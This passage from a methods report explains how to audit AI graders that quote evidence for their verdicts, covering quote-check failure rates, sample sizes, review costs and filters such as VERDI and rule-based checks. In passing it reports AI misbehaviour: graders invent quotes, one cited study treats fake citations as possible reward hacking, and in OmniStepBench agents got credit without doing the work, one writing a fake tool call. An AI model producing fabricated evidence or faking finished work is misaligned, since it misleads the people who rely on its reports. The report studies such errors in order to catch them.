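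This table can't be used to rank the systems, because the rates depend heavily on how each study counted. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) used a program to look up the citations in four systems' legal texts in a national registry. With one copy of the registry, the systems had hallucination rates of 15–21%. With a copy built ten weeks later, the rates for the same texts were 0.1–1.1%, and the systems ranked in a different order. Similarly, TenetBench's failure rate for graders' quotes is 37.7% with an exact search and 6.3% with the most tolerant matching rule.

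Researchers must also choose which claims to match each citation to. GPT-4.1-mini tends to put its citations at the end of an answer. When Zhang and colleagues matched each citation only to the nearest claim before it, 50% of the model's claims had a citation, compared with 84% when they matched each citation to up to three preceding claims.

Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. The length of the graded text probably matters too, since a long text gives a short invented quote more chances to match by accident and makes the right passage harder to find. Kasner and colleagues' texts ranged from translations averaging 26 words to news articles averaging 914.

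Some of the models are also old. Shergadwala tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, among others, and newer models may give steadier reasons.

Even within one study, a model's small lead may disappear when the models are run again. Zhang and colleagues ran every model three times and measured the share of claims with faithful quotes that fully supported them. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in the first run, 73.5% to 72.0%, but lost in the second, 69.0% to 78.5%.

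### From quotes to verdicts

If a grader gives several quotes for each verdict, the share of verdicts with a bad quote is higher than the share of bad quotes. Suppose a share *p* of quotes is absent from the text, each verdict has *n* quotes, and the errors are independent. Then

share of verdicts with at least one absent quote = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At TenetBench's rate of 6.3%, this gives:

| Quotes | Chance that at least one is absent |
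|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 27.8% |
| 20 | 72.8% |

With three quotes per verdict, about 18% of verdicts would contain an absent quote. The last row could describe an essay graded on 20 criteria with one quote each, and nearly three quarters of such essays would have at least one absent quote.

Errors probably aren't independent, because a text with unusual formatting or spelling can cause errors in several quotes at once. If all three quotes for a verdict were always good or bad together, only 6.3% of verdicts would be affected. If no verdict had more than one bad quote, 18.9% would be affected, so the 18% figure is close to the worst case.

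A study can also count a verdict as faulty only when it has no good quote, and then extra quotes lower the rate. Zhang and colleagues counted claims this way. GPT-5.4-mini copied 5.5% of its quotes unfaithfully, but only 3.5% of its claims lacked a faithful quote, because many claims had more than one quote. A developer should report both the share of verdicts with any bad quote, which shows how many need attention, and the share with no good quote, which leave the reviewer with nothing to check.

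### Estimating the rate for one's own grader

Finding absent quotes doesn't require a sample, because a program can check every quote and a person can read the ones that fail. Finding irrelevant quotes does, because people have to read them. The developer should draw verdicts at random and decide beforehand what counts as a bad one. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *E*, the number of verdicts needed is roughly

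*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

If the developer expects a rate of about 6% and wants to estimate it to within two percentage points, they need a sample of 542 verdicts. For an expected rate of 30% and a margin of five points, they need 323.

After people have labelled the sample, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval that also works for rates near zero. Here *p* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96:

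(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 18 of 300 verdicts are bad, the rate is 6.0% and the interval runs from 3.8% to 9.3%.

The Wilson formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is rarely true of verdicts on the same text. Piccioli and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole judgments instead of single citations. Their interval for the 11.7% hallucination rate runs from 6.6% to 17.8%, while the Wilson formula would give 8.4% to 16.2%. Their 264 citations therefore gave only about as much precision as 130 independent ones would. The simplest remedy is to draw one verdict from each of many texts.

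A support checker can make the sample more efficient, but only if people also read some of the verdicts it accepts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a pipeline to look for fabricated references, and people labelled a sample from each of four groups. They found that 48 of 60 references the pipeline had called fabricated were fabricated, but that only 12 of 20 that an automatic verifier had accepted without further review were correct.

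*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) hand-checked 25 claims that an AI judge had flagged as unsupported. In 38% of the cases it categorised, the judge had objected to sentences that merely introduced or summed up an answer. The paper multiplied the judge's flag rate by the share of flags that were real hallucinations to estimate a hallucination rate of about 8%, which it calls a lower bound.

The developer can include both groups with this formula:

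rate = *f* × *b* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

Here *f* is the share of verdicts that the checker flags, *b* is the share of flagged verdicts that people find bad, and *m* is the share of accepted verdicts that they find bad. Suppose the checker flags 15% of verdicts. People read 100 of the flagged verdicts and find 50 bad, then read 200 of the accepted ones and find 10 bad. The estimated rate is 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 11.8%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Counting every flag as an error would give 15%, and counting only confirmed flags would give 7.5%.

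## How much audit work the checks save

Checks on a grader's quotes can save an auditor time in two ways. They can pick out the verdicts that need a person, so the auditor reviews fewer of them, and they can mark the passage to look at, which may make each review faster. The cost of an audit that relies on flags is

hours = (*N* × *f* × *t* + *n* × *s*) / 60

Here *N* is the number of verdicts, *f* is the share the checks flag, and *t* is the number of minutes it takes to review a flagged verdict. The second term covers verdicts that passed, of which the auditor draws *n* at random and spends *s* minutes on each. Reviewing every verdict would take *N* × *t* / 60 hours, and the saving is that figure minus the formula's total.

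### The cost at three minutes a review

TenetBench provides real counts for the formula, including 1,343 violation verdicts. This example assumes that each verdict takes three minutes to review, which is not much time. For one of the models in the study, the median complete answer had 3,494 characters, or roughly 500 words, and the reviewer also has to read the clause.

| What the auditor reviews | Verdicts | Hours |
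|---|---|---|
| every verdict | 1,343 | 67 |
| quotes that fail an exact search | 506 | 25 |
| quotes that still fail after markdown is removed | 218 | 11 |
| quotes that fail the most tolerant rule | 85 | 4 |

Removing the markdown before the search saves the auditor 14 hours of checking faithful quotes. Accepting the shortened and reordered quotes without checking them would save almost seven more hours, but some of them may have changed the meaning, so they are still worth checking.

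None of these figures is a saving yet, because they all set *n* to zero, which treats every verdict with a genuine quote as correct. A genuine quote may still be clipped, irrelevant or one-sided. The human labels in the same study allow a rough estimate of how many of these verdicts could be wrong. The agreement coefficients that Anichkov and colleagues published for 1,200 items imply that their grader matched the final human label about 93% of the time on whether an answer broke the clause. If 7% of the 1,125 verdicts that pass after markdown removal were wrong, an auditor who read only the flagged verdicts would miss all 79 errors. The real number could be quite different, since the 7% covers verdicts of every kind and includes disagreements about whether a violation was full or partial.

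Flagged verdicts would still be the best place to start an audit if verdicts with bad quotes were wrong more often than others. This is plausible, but the TenetBench paper doesn't split its human labels by whether the quote was found. It therefore can't show whether auditing flagged verdicts finds more errors per hour than auditing randomly chosen ones.

### Sampling the verdicts that passed

A random sample of the passed verdicts limits how many errors the checks can have missed. If 1% of them were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no wrong verdict only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). So if the auditor reviews 300 and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a tolerated error rate *e*, the number of verdicts needed is roughly

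*n* = 3 / *e*

Halving the tolerated rate doubles the sample size. The next table adds the sample to the 218 flagged verdicts, still at three minutes per verdict, and assumes that the auditor finds no errors in the sample.

| Tolerated error rate | Sample | Total hours | Saving against reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 14 | 79% |
| 2% | 149 | 18 | 73% |
| 1% | 299 | 26 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 41 | 39% |
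| 0.3% | 998 | 61 | 9% |

An auditor who tolerates up to 5% wrong verdicts saves four fifths of the work, but at a limit of 0.3% sampling saves too little to be worthwhile. These figures apply to judging the grader, including the verdicts it will give on similar texts later. If only this batch matters, about 250 reviews are enough for the 1% limit and about 440 for 0.5%, because the auditor will catch any errors in the verdicts they read.

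The sample size hardly depends on the batch size, so the checks save a larger share of the work in large audits. With ten times as many verdicts and the same share of flags, reviewing the flags would take 109 hours and reviewing the sample still only 15. The saving at the 1% limit would rise from 62% to 82%. A teacher with 300 verdicts to check saves almost nothing at that limit.

Even a grader that is wrong on only 0.5% of verdicts, half the tolerated rate, would show at least one error in a sample of 300 about 78% of the time. One error in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need about 475 verdicts with only one error to bring it back to 1%. The auditor should decide beforehand whether to extend the sample after an error, and by how much, because an auditor who keeps drawing verdicts until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95%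 confidence.

At the 7% disagreement rate estimated for TenetBench, a sample of 300 verdicts would contain about 21 disputed ones. The auditor could then estimate that the error rate is between 5% and 11%, and would have reason to review many more verdicts or fix the grader. This takes 15 hours, which is less trouble than discovering the errors after publishing the results.

The reviewer's own mistakes also matter when the limit is this low. In TenetBench, three qualified annotators all gave the same answer about a violation on only 75% of items, and a fourth person settled the rest. A single reviewer of 300 verdicts will therefore record some disagreements that aren't the grader's fault, so a second person should read the disputed verdicts. Even if the first reviewer disputed 15% of the sample, this would add only 45 reviews, or a little over two hours. The second person should also read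 some of the undisputed verdicts, because the first reviewer may have agreed with some of the grader's errors.

The reviewer should also reach their own verdict on each sampled case before seeing the grader's. Anichkov and colleagues hid the grader's verdicts from their annotators because people shown a model's verdict tend to ratify it, which earlier research calls the rubber-stamp effect. Seeing the quote first may have much the same effect, because it reveals which way the grader ruled. A blind reviewer therefore has to read the whole text without the quoted passage marked, so *s* may well be larger than *t*.

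### Do marked passages make reviews faster?

The second kind of saving is less time per review. The timed studies of this date from 2023 and 2024, so the AI systems in them are outdated, though how people read has presumably changed less. Most of the studies timed people checking AI-written text against a source.

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method in which a language model writes text from a table of data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Instead of writing a value from the table, the model writes a reference to its field. Software then fills in the value, and a reader can hover over it to see where it came from. In a human study, the references cut the average time to verify a text by 20%.

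Three of the researchers checked those references on 20 basketball reports, and more than 99% pointed to the correct field. Searching the table for the same value afterwards found the correct field less than half the time, partly because the same number can appear in several places. A grader's quotes are less dependable than SymGen's references, and a reviewer who has learned not to trust the marks will probably save less time.

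In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model first chose short passages from its sources, then wrote each sentence from them and cited those passages. People checked facts in roughly half the time they took with conventional citations, which point to whole documents. The amount of cited text shrank far more, from an average of 2,153 tokens to 65 for each sentence of an answer to a question, and from 844 to 93 for each sentence of a summary. Reading is evidently only part of the work, since the person must also understand the claim and decide whether the passage supports it.

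In some tasks, shorter citations are also less likely to support the text that cites them. When checked with an entailment model, the cited text supported 88.7% of summary sentences with whole-document citations and 79.5% with the short ones. For answers to questions, the share rose from 49.8% to 78.7% with the short citations. A reviewer can read an incomplete quote quickly, but then has to look for the rest of the evidence or accept the verdict without it.

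The closest work to auditing a grader comes from translation, where people mark the errors in a translated segment and then score it. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) compared annotators who marked errors from scratch with annotators who corrected an AI system's marks. The time per segment fell from 58 seconds to 52, about 10%. The time per marked error fell much more, from 71 seconds to 31, but mainly because the annotators with AI help marked three times as many errors (1.6 per segment, compared with 0.5). An auditor has a fixed number of verdicts to check, so the 10% figure is more relevant.

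Simplifying the task saved more time than the AI marks did. In the unassisted method in that comparison, from *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators rate how serious each error is but don't record its type. It was 32% faster than MQM, an older method in which trained annotators also classify the errors. For a grading audit, this suggests having the reviewer judge only whether the verdict stands, and classifying bad quotes only in a smaller sample.

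The annotators marked no errors in most segments where the AI had marked none. The translation study takes this as a sign that the AI missed little, but marked evidence can also lead reviewers to read less of the unmarked text. The study found that skipping these segments would save up to 24% of the budget with almost no effect on the results. Those results were rankings of translation systems, which, unlike a student's grade, can stay accurate despite many errors on single segments.

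*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) is a larger and more recent comparison that covers the support check. GPT-4o and human assessors judged on a three-level scale whether cited documents supported AI-written answers, using 45 submissions on 36 topics. The assessors' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The paper's main results measure agreement rather than time, so they don't show whether editing was faster.

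Agreement may have risen from 56% to 72% because GPT-4o's labels helped the assessors avoid mistakes, or because the assessors accepted labels they would otherwise have disputed. The study offers some evidence for the first explanation. When an independent person judged cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed, that person's labels correlated better with GPT-4o's. Even so, the assessors who edited GPT-4o's labels changed 28% of them, which is far too many for an auditor to skip the reading.

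None of these studies timed people reviewing a rubric grader's verdict with the quote beside it, so the 10% to 50% savings in time they report are only a rough guide. Savings of that size would cut the 67 hours for all 1,343 TenetBench verdicts to between 34 and 60. A developer can measure the effect by showing the marks on a random half of the verdicts and timing each review. If review times typically vary by about half their average, 100 verdicts in each group will usually be enough to detect a 20% difference. The developer should also compare how many errors reviewers miss in each group, because reviewers may be faster only because they are less careful.

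The two savings don't combine well. TenetBench's 85 absent quotes have no passage to mark, and the reviewers of the random sample should work without marks. Marks could therefore speed up only the reviews of the 133 shortened or reordered quotes, where a program can usually mark a likely passage. If marks made those reviews 20% faster, they would save 80 minutes out of the 26 hours.

Marks are more useful for an extra step in which a person reads every passed quote in its sentence but not the rest of the text. At half a minute each, the 1,125 passed quotes would take about nine hours. The reviewer would notice irrelevant or clipped quotes, but not advice that the text withdraws a page later. An automatic support check does the same job with less human time. At the false alarm rates the legal study measured, 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would add two to six hours of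 reviewing sound quotes, and it would also miss many of the bad ones.

### Choosing verdicts by the grader's reasoning

Since a failed quote check may say little about whether the verdict is wrong, other signals may be better at choosing what a person reviews. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, take theirs from the reasoning that the grader writes before its verdict, so they need no further calls to a language model. They work at Indeed, a job-search company, where a grader checks AI-written text against documents such as résumés and job postings. VERDI computes three main signals:

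- **Step-verdict alignment** is the share of the grader's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict.
- **Claim-level margin** is the share of the checked claims that fall on the majority side. It is 1 if all of them point the same way and 0.5 if they are evenly split.
- **The evidence grounding score** is the share of quoted text that a program can find in the source document, counting a quote as found if at least 80% of its tokens match.

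A small statistical model combines these with four simpler counts, such as the number of hedging words, into one confidence score. The developer fits the model to verdicts that people have labelled, then sends the verdicts with the lowest confidence to a reviewer.

The paper reports results for three of the company's criteria, with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. The column for correct flags is calculated from the published figures.

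| Criterion | Verdicts that were wrong | Flagged | Wrong verdicts caught | Flags that were correct | Unflagged verdicts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claims about the candidate match the résumé | 17% | 18% | 71% | 69% | 5% |
| job details are accurate | 16% | 23% | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| the chosen skills are relevant | 12% | 22% | 79% | 42% | 3% |

At three minutes a review, a person reading the flagged verdicts would find between 8 and 14 wrong ones an hour, about four times as many as by reading at random. This helps anyone who wants to correct as many verdicts as possible in a limited time. It isn't enough for an auditor who tolerates a 1% error rate, because 3% to 5% of the unflagged verdicts are wrong. For the first criterion, the other published figures imply that this share is closer to 6%. The checks might also work somewhat less well on new verdicts, because the researchers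 used the threshold that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones and don't describe testing it on a separate set.

The quotes contributed very little to these predictions. Qi and colleagues tested a version without the evidence grounding score and the claim-level margin. They measured how often the confidence score ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the company's data with GPT-4.1-mini, the full version scored 0.832 and the reduced one 0.834. With GPT-5.4-mini, the scores were 0.754 and 0.740, and on two public datasets the two versions differed by 0.003 or less. Perhaps these graders seldom invented quotes, so the grounding score rarely varied. The 80% threshold would also accept many misquotes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the verdicts with bad quotes are the wrong ones.

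Step-verdict alignment, the strongest of the three signals, misses many of the grader's errors. On FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, 59% of the errors had an alignment of at least 0.8, meaning that the reasoning mostly agreed with the wrong verdict. If a grader misreads a passage and then reasons correctly from the misreading, the mistake doesn't show in its trace. Qi and colleagues conclude that no signal computed afterwards could detect these errors. That is true of signals taken from the trace, but a reviewer or a second model that reads the source can find them.

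The alignment score can also penalise correct verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, the grader verifies two claims about a candidate, finds a third false and correctly returns a fail. Only one of the three steps supports the fail, so the paper's formula should give an alignment of 0.33. The paper gives 0.67, which is still low enough to reduce the confidence. Any rubric that fails a text for a single fault will produce cases like this, and the developer could avoid them by counting verified claims as neutral.

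VERDI works best on criteria that compare a claim with a document. For a criterion about exaggeration and overpromising in the AI-written text, its confidence score did slightly worse than chance with GPT-4.1-mini (0.459).

### A rule-based filter before a second judge

A different kind of filter looks for simple signs that a good score can't be right. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models as agents that had to carry out tasks and usually leave a file with the result. An AI grader helped produce 4,096 of the scores, and it sometimes gave credit to agents that had done nothing. The researchers therefore wrote rules that flag a positive score when there is little evidence of work, based on whether the agent, for example, wrote a file or called a tool.

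The rules flagged 182 scores, or 4.4%. A second judge from a different model family, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the task, the agent's record, its files, the rubric, and the first grader's score and rationale. It found 143 of the flagged scores unsupported, and the program set those to zero.

| What went wrong | Scores |
|---|---|
| the agent repeated itself until it ran out of room, but got credit | 86 |
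| the grader mistook the rubric's reference answer for the agent's answer | 26 |
| the agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but never ran the tool | 20 |
| the output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| the agent ran out of time, but got credit | 4 |

A quote check could catch the kind of error in the second row. In one case, an agent was asked to find anomalies in a table and answered that there were none. The grader had read about two anomalies in the reference answer and credited the agent with finding both. If the grader had needed to quote the agent's answer, a search would have found the quoted words only in the reference answer. A quote check would miss the error in the third row. One agent wrote the correct answer inside a fake command to save a file, so the words were in the record but the file didn't exist.

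Human experts independently scored 100 of the agents' records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first grader's scores differed from theirs by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores by 0.049. This halving probably overstates the benefit. If the audit changes scores only by setting them to zero, each of its 143 corrections can remove at most one point of error, which would lower the average difference across all 4,096 scores by at most 0.035. In the sample, the average difference fell by 0.049, so the sample must have contained more than its share of corrected scores.

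The experts' sample also doesn't show how many errors the rules missed. The second judge reviewed only the flagged scores, and the rules don't check for scores that are too low, so an agent that did good work but got a zero would keep that score.

The methods can be compared only roughly, because none of the studies measured everything an auditor needs.

| Method | Share flagged | Flags that were correct | Wrong verdicts caught |
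|---|---|---|---|
| TenetBench's quote check, ignoring markdown | 16% | not reported | not reported |
| VERDI, on three criteria | 18–23% | 42–69% | 71–88% |
| OmniStepBench's rules | 4% | 79%, according to the second judge | not reported |

Rules like OmniStepBench's take the least work to start with because they need few labelled verdicts. Most of their flags seem to be right, but somebody has to notice a kind of error before a rule can check for it. A confidence score like VERDI's can find errors that nobody has listed, but it has to be fitted on labelled verdicts, and the company had about 476 for each criterion. Labelling that many at three minutes each would take about 24 hours, more than half of the 41 hours saved in the TenetBench example at the 1% limit.

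Borrowing a score fitted to other data avoids some of this work. A score fitted to FEVER reached 0.761 on the company's verdicts, compared with 0.855 for one fitted to the company's own data. A score fitted to news summaries reached only 0.574. A developer who borrows a score should test it on the random sample of verdicts, which the audit needs anyway. If the wrong verdicts in the sample don't have lower confidence than the right ones, the developer's time is better spent checking a larger random sample.
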